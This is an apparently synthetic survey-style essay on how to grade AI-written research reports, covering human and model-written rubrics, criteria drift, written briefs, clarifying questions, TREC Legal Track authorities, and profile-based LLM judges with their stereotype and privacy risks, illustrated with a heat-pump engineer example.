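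In *RubricBench* (2026), people using a rubric to choose between two answers picked the correct one 92% of the time when people had written the rubric, but only 61% of the time when Gemini had. When Gemini did the choosing, its accuracy was 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own, barely better than chance. Since people and the model both did much worse with the generated rubrics, the rubrics were probably at fault. One generated rubric put following instructions to the letter ahead of safety. The size of the gap is less certain, because the people who wrote the human rubrics may have known which answer was correct and written items that pointed to it.

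Having a model improve an expert's rubric can also backfire. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reword their criteria and add qualifiers and examples, agreement between the LLM judge and people fell by 15 to 22 points. Short examples written by experts raised agreement by 1 to 4 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewording shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

Models write better rubrics when they have more than the request to work from. According to *SoK*, the generated rubrics that fell short of expert ones in earlier comparisons came from models without a reference solution. In essay scoring, rubrics refined using answers that people had already scored matched detailed human-written ones. Hwang and colleagues extracted important content from several reports and merged it into a rubric. Annotators who had just compared reports on a question then ranked three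 rubrics for it, and they preferred the merged rubric significantly more often than one written by a person or one written by a model using the *DeepResearch Bench* method.

That result and *RubricBench*'s seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Hwang and colleagues asked which rubric covered the important content best and was most usable, which gave a thorough list an advantage, while *RubricBench* measured whether a rubric led to the correct choice. A list merged from several heat-pump reports could be thorough and still give the engineer's field measurements the same weight as a history of the technology. If no report mentioned subsidy thresholds, the list wouldn't mention them either.

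*CriticGen* (2026) writes a rubric after reading the particular answer it will grade. On 240 pairs of questions and answers, people rated these rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.33 for fixed ones. The ratings for coverage were closer (4.24 against 4.03). Writing the rubric after reading the answer is helpful for giving feedback on that answer, but riskier for comparing two reports, because each report might get a rubric that suits it.

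The model wasn't given the real reason for the request in any of these comparisons, so they don't show whether a model would still write worse items than a person if both knew about the subsidy.

### Criteria that change with reading

Even the requester may not be able to write the right rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. In the assigned task, the model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The developers used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for the user to edit. The user also grades individual outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those grades.

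The developers changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They saw two forms of it, both in five of the nine developers: adding a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and reinterpreting an existing criterion. Two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

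People could also mean different things by the same written criterion. Everyone wanted no hashtags in the output. One developer meant that the model should ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second developer.

This was a small study of short outputs, and each developer had at most 40 minutes. Their criteria might have settled with more time, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs and a new model would produce different ones. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common errors in students' work. Research reports contain many more surprises than a list of names, so criteria probably drift at least as often there, although the study didn't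 include any reports.

Drift makes it harder to use askers' explanations as rubrics. Salemi and Zamani prefer an asker's explanation to her choice of a favourite answer, partly because she never sees all the possible answers. But she normally writes the explanation before seeing any answers, so it can't include what she would have learned from reading them.

Drift can improve a rubric or weaken it. After reading a report full of field measurements from a mild coast, the engineer might add that measurements must come from places with winters like her region's, which she had needed all along but hadn't thought to write down. But after five reports without suitable field data, she might start accepting manufacturers' figures, and scores would rise even though the reports were no better. That could be the right decision if the field data doesn't exist, but not if the systems failed to find it.

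A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and the requester correct it. Eight of the nine developers who used EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and most then deleted some and added one or two of their own. Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool, choosing EvalGen's criteria themselves. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and the automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%, while both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical calls, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five.

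To compare research systems this way, the requester should read a report from each system before she finalises the rubric, so that the rubric isn't based on only one system's reports. The judge then has to rescore every report with the final rubric, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

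## Briefs, clarifying questions and a person graders can ask

A requester who corrects a rubric still has to break her needs into items, and some of her standards may be lost when she does. She can also give graders the context directly by writing it down, letting them read her answers to the report writer's questions, or answering their own questions when they are unsure. Search researchers tried versions of all three long before AI systems wrote reports.

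### Written briefs

The TREC narratives mentioned earlier are short written briefs that can include rules nobody could work out from a topic's title. For example, the narrative for a 1997 topic on international organised crime required a relevant document to identify a criminal organisation and what it did, so vague mentions of the drug trade didn't count.

A narrative mostly covers which documents count, and rarely why the searcher wants them. TREC's HARD track, which ran from 2003 to 2005, added some of this context. In its first year, the person who wrote a topic also recorded their purpose, such as background reading or finding a specific answer, and how familiar they were with the subject. Systems could send that person a one-page form of questions to fill in within three minutes. The same person then judged the documents, separating those that were only on topic from those that also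 met the recorded preferences. By those rules, a beginner's guide to heat pumps would be on topic for the engineer but wrong for her level of knowledge. The track tested whether systems could use the context, but because the searcher was also the judge, it didn't test whether a stranger could grade with it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a brief helps graders who don't know the requester. On simple judgements of relevance, Parry and colleagues' annotators agreed about as often without a narrative as Voorhees's assessors did with one. The two studies used different documents and judges, so this doesn't show that narratives are useless. For long reports, the best evidence comes from *DEER*, where a page of expert guidance brought LLM judges closer to experts' verdicts. A requester could state her purpose and constraints in about a page too, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

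### Who sees the answers to clarifying questions

When a deep research product asks the requester questions before it starts, the answers give graders a ready-made record of context. As described earlier, invented records like this changed LLM judges' verdicts on chat answers, but here the record would come from the requester.

The record exists only if the system asks clarifying questions. Wen and colleagues checked how their three research agents reacted to requests with missing details. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports from agents that hadn't noticed, perhaps because agents notice only the larger gaps. The agents' instructions didn't warn them that a request might be incomplete, so products with a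 built-in question step may do better.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, measured how asking the requester questions affects long reports. They took 100 requests from *DeepResearch Bench*, each with an existing report, and had a model shorten them by 10% to 90%. Seven models then wrote new reports from the shortened requests, once without asking questions and once with up to five rounds of questions (one during planning, three during research and one before writing). GPT-5.1 played the requester. It could read the existing report but was told to give only general guidance and not reveal the report's contents. The score, out of 100, averages four measures of how closely the new report resembles the existing one and one measure of how well it covers the original request.

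| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Average rounds used | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 1.3 | $0.47 → $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 1.9 | $0.99 → $2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 3.4 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 2.7 | $0.15 → $0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 1.1 | $0.19 → $0.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 3.1 | $0.14 → $0.13 |
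| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 4.6 | $0.02 → $0.03 |

Asking questions produced an average gain of 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.8. More questions didn't reliably produce a larger gain, since Grok gained about 8 points from roughly one round of questions. Asking also made 19.9% of the reports worse. In a test on 30 tasks with two of the models, questions during planning helped more than questions at any other single stage.

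Two people also answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, in place of the simulated requester. The average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8 with their answers and to 78.4 with the simulated ones, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on a model playing the requester. But nobody in the study needed any of these reports, and reports score higher the more they resemble one particular report, though many others could have suited the request.

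The graders in *IDRBench* work from the existing report and the original request, neither of which the writer sees, rather than from the answers the writer received. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, set up a similar test with 518 requests based on real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu. They removed details such as a date or place from each request. A model could then ask one to three questions, and a simulated user answered only from the full request, replying "unknown" if the request didn't contain the answer. Another model rewrote the shortened request using only those answers, and a search agent researched the rewritten request. The score is the weighted share of facts from an earlier answer to the full request that the agent also found.

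In one example, the full request is for the best universities in Europe for master's study in AI, and the shortened version is "best universities for AI". If the model asks about the region, the reply mentions Europe but not the master's degree, so the answer still loses points for missing facts about master's courses. Asking one question raised the average score of every model tested, and asking two or three usually raised it further. Many questions didn't help, though, because models often asked only about the region when the full request didn't mention one.

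In both benchmarks, the designers removed information from the requests, so there is always something worth asking. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before research begins. It reports only modest gains on benchmark requests in their original, detailed form and larger gains on simplified ones.

Grading against the full request is the right way to test whether a system asks good questions, since it loses points when it fails to ask one. Grading against the record of answers tests whether the system used what the requester told it. Suppose a system asks the engineer about her purpose and climate but not about evidence, then recommends a subsidy threshold for −25 °C nights based on laboratory ratings. A grader with the record would score this report highly. A grader who knew all her requirements would reject it, and the difference between the two scores shows how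 much the system lost by not asking about evidence. A grader with only the nine-word request might mark the report down for ignoring milder climates, which would penalise the system for using her answer. Evaluators should therefore keep the record and score the report against both it and the full request. They can't fill every gap by having the system ask more, because users tire of repeated questions.

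### A senior lawyer with the final say

In a lawsuit, one side can require the other to hand over every document on a subject, and someone has to decide which documents qualify. TREC's Legal Track tested ways to automate this work from 2006 to 2011. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) reconstructs the track's history from 102 documents and seven interviews with organisers. Computer scientists who took part struggled with the vague requests. One, for instance, covered payments to foreign government officials but didn't make clear whether legitimate payments counted.

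In 2008 the organisers assigned each request a "Topic Authority", an experienced lawyer who played the senior attorney responsible for the response. Oard, Hedin and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* that the teams' job was to apply this lawyer's idea of relevance to the whole collection, without having to weigh other reasonable ideas. The lawyer could take strategy into account, since a broad reading of the request reduces the risk that the other side complains of missing documents, while a narrow one discloses less.

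*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes the larger 2009 round. The organisers invented a securities fraud lawsuit with seven document requests. Eleven teams searched about 848,000 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For each request, a team could use up to ten hours of the authority's time to ask questions by email, arrange calls or get rulings on sample documents. The teams then classified every message as relevant or not.

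To score the teams, law students, lawyers and professional review firms judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. These first-pass reviewers had detailed guidelines, compiled largely from the authority's answers to the teams, and could also ask the authority questions. The teams then saw the judgements and could appeal, with written reasons, against any they thought wrong, and the authority's ruling was final.

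The reviewers judged 49,285 documents. Teams appealed 2,976 of the judgements (6%), and the authorities overturned 2,652 of those (89%). Like the outsiders in Sakai and colleagues' study, the reviewers were too generous. The authorities overturned 29% of all "relevant" judgements but only 2.6% of "not relevant" ones.

The authority reversed 54% of the "relevant" judgements for a request about energy schedules and bids, compared with 2.5% for one about football and gambling. Teams had found the energy request so hard to interpret that the organisers allowed four extra hours of consultation. Volunteers judged the energy documents and a professional firm judged the football ones, so unfamiliarity with the subject may not fully explain the difference.

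The 2008 round had only three requests and four teams, and the authorities upheld 762 of 966 appeals (79%). The corrections raised the teams' scores on the request that drew nearly all the appeals, but didn't change the teams' ranking on any request. This fits the earlier finding that system rankings stay much the same even when judges disagree a good deal.

It is less clear how much the consultation helped. In 2008 a team from the company H5 spent 485 minutes with the authority on one request and scored 0.71 on F1, which combines how many relevant documents a team finds with how few irrelevant ones it includes. The other three teams spent 5 to 105 minutes and scored 0.05 to 0.26, but H5 may have scored higher because it had better methods. Across the more reliable results from 2009, the correlation between consultation time and score was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to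 0.73. The authorities thought the quality of the conversations mattered more than their length.

The appeals could also miss errors that reviewers and teams shared, because a team had no reason to challenge a mistake that matched its own answer. On a request about financial analysts, one team made no appeals and the other made few, and Hedin and colleagues consider the resulting scores unreliable.

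### Plain errors or matters of opinion

An 89% reversal rate looks like strong evidence that strangers can't judge on someone else's behalf. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) asked whether the reviewers had reasonably disagreed or made mistakes.

They first show with a game that disagreement doesn't prove a question is subjective. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, were shown 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those that were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. They gave nine different sets of answers. Every T had a right answer, because its height differed from its width by more than 5%. The players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

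Grossman and Cormack then reread about 620 of the documents on which an authority had reversed a reviewer. Using the request and the authority's written guidelines, they marked each document as clearly relevant, clearly not relevant or arguable. They judged the authority clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable, although they had expected most to be borderline. Typical errors included accepting an email with the phrase "rip it to shreds" as evidence of document shredding, and accepting one about baseball for the football request. The arguable cases included an email about deleting spare copies of a list, which might or might not count as destroying documents.

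The authorities weren't always consistent either. Grossman was the authority for the request about document destruction. Cormack reread 100 of her reversals and found ten that he disputed or thought arguable. She judged those ten again without seeing her earlier rulings, and confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the hardest cases, so the result doesn't give her overall error rate, but it shows that a requester may rule differently on a close case the second time.

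The study probably overstates the share of plain errors. Grossman and Cormack argue that the selection favoured controversial documents, since teams and reviewers had disagreed about all of them. But teams had to justify each appeal in writing, which gave them a reason to choose cases they could clearly win. The researchers weren't independent, as they acknowledge, because the team from Cormack's university had made about half of the successful appeals.

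Even so, the finding is a reason not to blame missing context too quickly. These reviewers had the context in writing, and most of their reversed judgements came from failing to apply it. When graders disagree about a report, someone should first check their verdicts against the request and any brief they had, because a longer brief won't help if a grader overlooked a table.

Despite this finding, missing context may still matter when graders have no brief. The football guidelines, for example, excluded jokes about football unless they mentioned a specific player, team or game. A reviewer who broke that rule made a plain error, but one who had never seen it would have had to guess. Judging whether an email concerns football is also much simpler than judging whether a report is useful. The safety researchers in *TASTE* also had a detailed brief, and only about a third of their disagreements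 came from misreading, confusing text or gaps in knowledge.

### What each method can carry

| Method | What it conveys well | What it tends to miss | Main cost to the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written brief | Purpose, prior knowledge, constraints and standards she can already state | Standards she hasn't yet had to apply | Writing about a page per request |
| Record of questions and answers | Details that the system thought to ask about | Anything it didn't ask about | Little, if the product asks anyway |
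| Named authority | Rulings on unexpected cases | Mistakes that nobody questions | Hours of availability while grading continues |

A purpose or a constraint is usually easy to write down, because the requester knew it before making the request. Standards are harder to write down. Delgado and colleagues note that a lawyer's idea of relevance could change during a review as new information came in. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly changed their criteria while grading. An authority can rule on a case that no brief anticipated, and the ruling can then be added to the brief, which is how the Legal Track's guidelines grew.

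Examples can also convey standards that are hard to put into words. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, describes one task in which reviewers received guidelines along with ten relevant and ten irrelevant documents for their request. They could also send questions to the authority through a "seek assistance" link on their screen. Three reviewers judged each document, and the majority decided.

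An authority can't replace the brief, because graders ask questions only when they are unsure, and disputes arise only when somebody disagrees. If every grader imagines that a newcomer asked for the heat-pump report, they may all confidently choose the explainer and never contact the engineer. In the Legal Track, the people who challenged the reviewers had already talked to the authority. An equivalent check for reports would send the requester a random sample of undisputed grades along with the disputed ones.

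The requester's time also limits how much graders can consult her. An authority in the Legal Track typically served up to four teams, which could take 40 hours before any appeals, although those hours supported thousands of judgements. A requester who wants one report won't spend a week explaining what she needs, but a benchmark that compares many systems on the same request could justify a few hours of her time.

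### A one-page brief for the heat-pump engineer

The engineer's brief could look like this:

> The request is for a summary of the evidence on heat pumps in cold climates. A housing agency will set the minimum efficiency that an air-source heat pump must reach to qualify for a subsidy, and the report should help it choose between possible thresholds. The reader is an engineer who knows how heat pumps work and how their efficiency is measured, so the report should leave out introductions to the technology. Winter nights in the region reach −25 °C, and evidence from milder places is useful only if it shows how efficiency changes as the temperature falls. Efficiency figures must come from measurements in occupied homes, because manufacturers' laboratory ratings can't support a threshold. For each study, the report should give the number of homes, the outdoor temperatures and who paid for it.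 A manufacturer whose products don't qualify may challenge the decision in court. Efficiency below −15 °C matters most, followed by the consequences of each threshold and then running costs. A report is unacceptable if it presents laboratory ratings as field results or recommends a threshold without field data from comparable winters. If that data doesn't exist, the report should make this clear. The agency hasn't decided whether to set one threshold or several for different climate zones, so graders shouldn't mark a report down for choosing either.

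With this brief, a grader no longer has to guess whether the requester is the engineer or the journalist. The tables of field measurements score higher than the explainer, although they lose points for not discussing thresholds. Without the brief's last entry, graders might penalise a report for disagreeing with a preference that the engineer doesn't have.

Suppose a third report relies on a study of 60 occupied homes where the coldest night was −19 °C and the manufacturer had installed the sensors. The study meets the rule about occupied homes, but the brief doesn't settle whether −19 °C is close enough or whether the agency can trust the sensors. Two graders disagree about whether to accept the study. Neither has misread anything, so they ask the engineer.

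She decides that the study can support a threshold for the milder part of the region but not for the coldest part. She also accepts the manufacturer's sensors, provided an independent laboratory has checked them. She had never considered who installs the sensors, so no questionnaire about her background would have revealed this standard. The evaluators add both decisions to the brief and recheck the reports they have already graded.

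Whether the report-writing system should see the brief depends on what the evaluators want to test. If the system sees the brief, the grades show how well it can meet known requirements. If the evaluators withhold the brief but let the system ask the engineer questions, the grades also show whether it can find out what she needs.

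## Inferred profiles and simulated requesters

Few people will write a page like the engineer's every time they want a report. A system can instead infer a profile of the requester from material that already exists, such as her papers, work files or past chats. A language model then acts as a simulated requester, reading the profile and grading reports on her behalf. This takes almost none of her time, but the grades are useful only if the profile is accurate and the model can tell from it what she would want.

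### From files to a profile

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, by Balepur and colleagues, describes the method in the most detail. In their research tool, MyScholarQA, a scientist picks a few papers. A language model reads them and writes a 25-sentence profile of the scientist, noting, for example, that their papers call for testing systems on real users. The model's instructions rule out anything that would apply to most researchers in the field. Each sentence cites the passages it is based on, and the scientist can edit it or switch it off. When the scientist asks a question, the tool uses the profile to propose actions, such as adding a section on metrics or skipping basic definitions. The scientist approves, changes or rejects each action before the tool writes the report.

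*Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) starts from messier material, such as drafts, emails and browsing logs. Its system condenses these into a record of the person's background, interests and preferred style of answer. It also searches the original files, along with public sources, while it writes.

Hong and colleagues built the user profiles in *UXBench Pro* mostly by applying fixed rules to an AI assistant's records. For example, one rule uses the price of a person's phone to place them in one of four spending bands. A template then turns all the categories into a one-sentence description of the person.

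These sources determine what a profile can contain. If the engineer's files include minutes of the agency's meetings about the subsidy, a system might find out why she wants the heat-pump report. Her published papers would show only her field and her usual standards of evidence.

### Grading on someone's behalf

The simplest method is to put the profile in the judge's prompt and ask which of two answers that person would prefer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding answers. A language model expanded short descriptions of four programmers into lists of what each would care about, and LLM judges compared answers on each item from that programmer's perspective. On the same coding problems, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons when judging for a beginner and in 88% when judging for an advanced programmer. A description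 of the user can therefore change a judge's verdict, but these figures don't show whether real beginners would have chosen the same way.

A judge can also predict whether the person would be satisfied with a single output, or compare the output with something the person wrote. Or a model can play the person in a conversation, reacting to each answer and deciding whether to continue. Researchers have checked all of these methods, but only some of the checks involved the people the models were supposed to represent.

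### What real users disliked

Balepur and colleagues first tested MyScholarQA without real users, like most work in their field. (Of 31 papers on personalisation at a large 2025 conference, they found only two that ran studies with real end users.) They paired existing research questions with the papers of computer scientists who hadn't asked them. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 97% of the profile sentences as consistent with the papers they cited and preferred the personalised actions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. MyScholarQA's reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

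Next, they recruited 21 computer science researchers who already used deep research tools and interviewed each for 90 minutes. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own. They corrected their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports, explaining their reasons aloud. This produced 1,044 judgements of individual profile sentences, proposed actions and how the reports carried out those actions.

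Participants liked 73% of what they judged. One researcher read all the judgements and sorted the complaints by cause, and another checked a sample of 60. The table shows the nine most common faults. Each percentage is a share of the complaints about that kind of output.

| Output | Fault | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
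| Profile | Presents something true of a few papers as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the whole field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misdescribes the user ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that it would narrow the report too much | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
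| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the action | 22.8% |

Two-thirds of the complaints about actions were that they would narrow the report too much or take it off the subject. A profile describes what someone usually works on, which may not be what they need this time. There was some sign of this fault in the offline measures, although Balepur and colleagues say those measures missed all nine faults. The LLM judge had marked 16% to 28% of personalised actions as conflicting with the question, compared with about 7% to 11% of generic ones.

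### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

For each of the nine faults, Balepur and colleagues matched every output a user had disliked for that reason with two outputs the same user had liked. They chose one at random and the other for its similar style. They gave four LLM judges the material the user had seen, such as the papers or the profile, along with a definition of the fault and six examples. The judges had to predict whether the user was satisfied, which meant wanting no changes, however minor.

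A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better on any fault. Giving them fewer examples or removing the definitions made little difference.

This is strong evidence against replacing these users with a prompted judge, but it doesn't show that the judges learned nothing from the profiles. Suppose a judge catches 60% of the disliked outputs and correctly passes 65% of the liked ones. It tells them apart better than a coin flip, but its accuracy is (60 + 2 × 65) / 3, or 63%, which is lower than the 67% from always guessing "satisfied".

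The tests were also small. The published percentages imply 18 to 43 disliked outputs per fault, and so 54 to 129 cases. With 54 cases, a judge would need to be right about 80% of the time to beat the constant guess convincingly. Balepur and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they were running many tests. All the users were computer scientists judging a single tool, and complaints from historians or engineers might be easier or harder to predict.

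The judges had no training on users' verdicts, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that such training might help. Hong and colleagues trained a judge on users' choices, and it was more accurate than prompted judges. But five reward models that Ma and colleagues trained on personal preferences picked the answer that met a user's criteria only 49% to 68% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash never scored below 72%, and it reached the 76% mentioned earlier without such training or a profile. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because the trained models were probably much smaller and the data had only one question per user. The users also hadn't chosen between the answers themselves.

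### The strongest evidence for automation

The best result for a profile-based judge comes from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Nine graduate students made 419 judgements, reading users' profiles and choosing which of two answers was more personalised and useful. An LLM judge with the same profiles agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time (kappa 0.80). Some of the choices may have been easy, because the answers came from two small models before and after extra training.

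This suggests that a developer could use an LLM judge instead of paying outsiders to read profiles. It doesn't conflict with the interviews, because the graduate students were strangers to the users and could have made the same mistakes about them as the judge.

Li and colleagues used documents by real people, including 20 writers of paper abstracts, 20 Reddit posters, five newsletter writers and five speakers. A system gets a short description of a text by one of these people and some of that person's earlier writing, and has to produce the text. The judge, DeepSeek R1, compares the result with the original and scores how well its content and style suit the person. On abstracts, Li and colleagues' system scored 7.82 out of 10 for content and 9.51 for style, while OpenAI's deep research product scored 5.40 and 7.55.

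Much of this lead probably comes from access to the person's files, since the commercial products relied mainly on the web. The inferred profile contributed less. When Li and colleagues added a profile to a simpler system with web search, its content score rose only from 5.25 to 5.38 on abstracts and from 4.86 to 5.32 on Reddit posts. The scores are also uncertain, because DeepSeek R1 both wrote the texts for Li and colleagues' system and judged them, and the paper reports no check of its ratings against human ratings.

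The dataset has a more basic limit as a test of research reports, because what people write can differ from what they want to read. The engineer's own report on the subsidy might explain heat pumps to councillors and quote the regulations at length. She would want neither in the report she requests, which should give her the evidence she needs to write her own.

### Simulated users and real ones

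Hong and colleagues compared simulated users with what real people did next. A profile doesn't show how someone talks to an assistant, so their simulator searches 135,915 real follow-up messages for ones that came after similar answers in similar conversations, and adds three of them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes the user's next message, rates the conversation on four scales (such as progress towards the user's goal) and decides whether to continue.

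To test this, Hong and colleagues had models take over 150 real conversations partway through, then compared the simulated messages with the ones the users had sent. For 11 of 12 models, the retrieved examples made the messages more similar in meaning to the real ones. But the examples rarely made the simulated users' feedback, such as likes and dislikes, more realistic. Only three of the ten models with complete results improved on each of the three feedback measures, and the average became slightly worse.

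A simulated requester could therefore sound like the engineer but approve a report she would reject, and its approval matters far more for grading than its wording.

When the simulator used a generic five-point scale, one model's four ratings all stayed at their first values in 82% of conversations, whatever the assistant did. Ratings changed much more often when the prompt described each score and asked for evidence, although Hong and colleagues tested that prompt on different models. Ratings also fell when the simulated user expressed displeasure, but the same model produced both, so this is weak evidence of how a real person would feel.

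### Right facts, wrong weight

A judge can know accurate facts about someone and still misjudge how much they matter. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, tested this on 403 invented chat histories. For every relevant fact, they decided in advance whether an answer had to respect it, could be guided by it or should ignore it. In one history, a user insists on online-only options but later prefers a mix of online and in-person ones. An answer that still offers only online options follows a preference the user did state but no longer holds.

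Each history came with one good answer and one with a deliberate fault. A judge saw one answer at a time and had to decide whether it used the history properly, too little or too much. On a sample of 100 histories, people recognised 94.4% of the answers that used the history too little, and the best LLM judge recognised 63.9%. Judges often claimed the opposite, that such an answer had relied on something irrelevant. Highlighting the relevant messages helped only slightly, so the main difficulty wasn't finding the facts.

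The judges were especially bad at noticing when an answer gave one relevant fact too much influence. Three of the stronger models caught only 26% to 43% of these cases, but 86% to 93% of the cases where a fact had too little influence. The most common complaint about MyScholarQA's actions was that they were too narrow, which looks like a similar mistake, so judges may be weakest at detecting one of the things real users dislike most.

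Suppose the engineer's files contain three reports on heat pumps in blocks of flats. A profile could accurately record that she works on flats, but the subsidy also covers detached houses. A judge that gives too much weight to her work on flats would prefer a report that discusses only flats, and could justify its choice by citing that work.

*PersEvalBench* has an advantage over real life because its designers decided how much each fact should count, whereas only the engineer knows how much her earlier work should count in her request. Two annotators also judged how much each fact should count, working independently and then settling their differences, and their final decisions matched the designers' 86% of the time.

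### Overclaimed expertise

Inferred profiles also contain unsupported claims. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and had them do six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their apartment. Another model, which agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample, checked whether the facts supported each claim. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims went beyond the facts. On average, 31% of claims were invented and about 11% were stereotypes, such as assumptions based on someone's job.

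It is almost impossible to describe an apartment from three unrelated facts without inventing details, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a profile based on a person's papers. But even for more concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, about 27% of claims were unsupported. The models also did poorly at reporting their unsupported claims. Those that reported the fewest tended to make the most, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models.

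Checking a profile against the papers it cites catches invented claims more easily than exaggerated ones. Almost all of MyScholarQA's profile sentences were consistent with their cited papers, yet users complained that some turned a detail of a few papers into a general trait. Other sentences credited users with deep expertise they didn't have. This mistake is easy to make because participants could include papers they hadn't written but admired or needed for a current project. If the engineer saved two papers on electricity grids because she was struggling to understand them, a profile might call her an expert on grids. A judge would then reward a report for leaving out the explanation she needed.

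### Stereotypes

When a profile contains little about a person's needs, a judge may rely on assumptions about similar people. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 openly available models rate how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, then compared the ratings with those of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated people.

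Adding a demographic profile seemed to change little on average, but it moved instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Asking a judge to grade as a member of a minority group could therefore make it worse at predicting that group's views. These ratings were of short texts rather than reports, but many profiles for personalised grading include the same demographic details.

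Fixed rules can stereotype people too. *UXBench Pro* can class anyone over 50 as "retired" based on age alone, so a judge might think that a 52-year-old engineer has stopped working. The simulated users also look exaggerated. Hong and colleagues classed a real person as a lenient judge of answers for as few as two likes in a month, but simulated lenient users gave explicit feedback in more than 97% of conversations.

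A model can also infer something insulting that the requester never mentioned. While checking profiles for their benchmark, Balepur and colleagues found one that described awkward phrasing in some papers as "suggesting a potential non-native English writing background". None of the interviewed users had a sentence like this in their profile. A user who saw one could delete it, but someone with a hidden profile wouldn't know that it was affecting the grades.

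### Privacy

Profiles can include details that people don't expect to affect how a judge grades an answer. Besides the price of a person's phone, the rules in *UXBench Pro* use the city where they live, signs that they own a house and whether they have a competing AI app installed. The users had agreed to let the company use their records for research. Hong and colleagues released only broad categories, and a model rewrote every request to remove identifying details. They warn that the categories may carry social bias and that nobody should use them for important decisions about individuals.

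Li and colleagues removed names and sensitive details from the writing in their dataset. This may not hide who wrote a published newsletter, because anyone could search for its sentences. Real emails and browsing logs would be even harder to anonymise, since they also contain information about other people.

Making a profile less specific protects the requester but can remove information a grader needs. Knowing about the subsidy and the possible court case would help a grader judge the heat-pump report, but the agency may want to keep both confidential, especially if the grader is an outside contractor.

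Errors in a stored profile can also affect every later report. Many of MyScholarQA's users still wanted the convenience of a stored profile, and one asked for a system "to know about me once then act accordingly". In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues found that most models kept adding guesses to a stored profile, and that the models that added the most almost never removed any.

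A safer arrangement would let the requester see the whole profile and choose which entries graders receive for each request. The engineer could share her rule about field measurements and the −25 °C winter nights, but withhold the threshold the agency is considering, which manufacturers would want to know.

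## When the requester does the grading

If the engineer grades the heat-pump reports herself, evaluators don't need a profile of her, because she already knows what she needs. People who judged results for their own search queries did slightly better than strangers. But the engineer asked for the report because she didn't know something, so she is a poor judge of some parts of it.

### Signals a requester gives

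A product can collect a requester's verdict without hiring graders. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists three signals the company checks when it tests a new version of ChatGPT: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A research product can also record edits and follow-up requests.

| Signal | What it can show | What it hides |
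|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether she liked the report when she read it | Her reasons, and the views of everyone who didn't click |
| Choice between two drafts | Which draft suits her better | Whether either is good enough |
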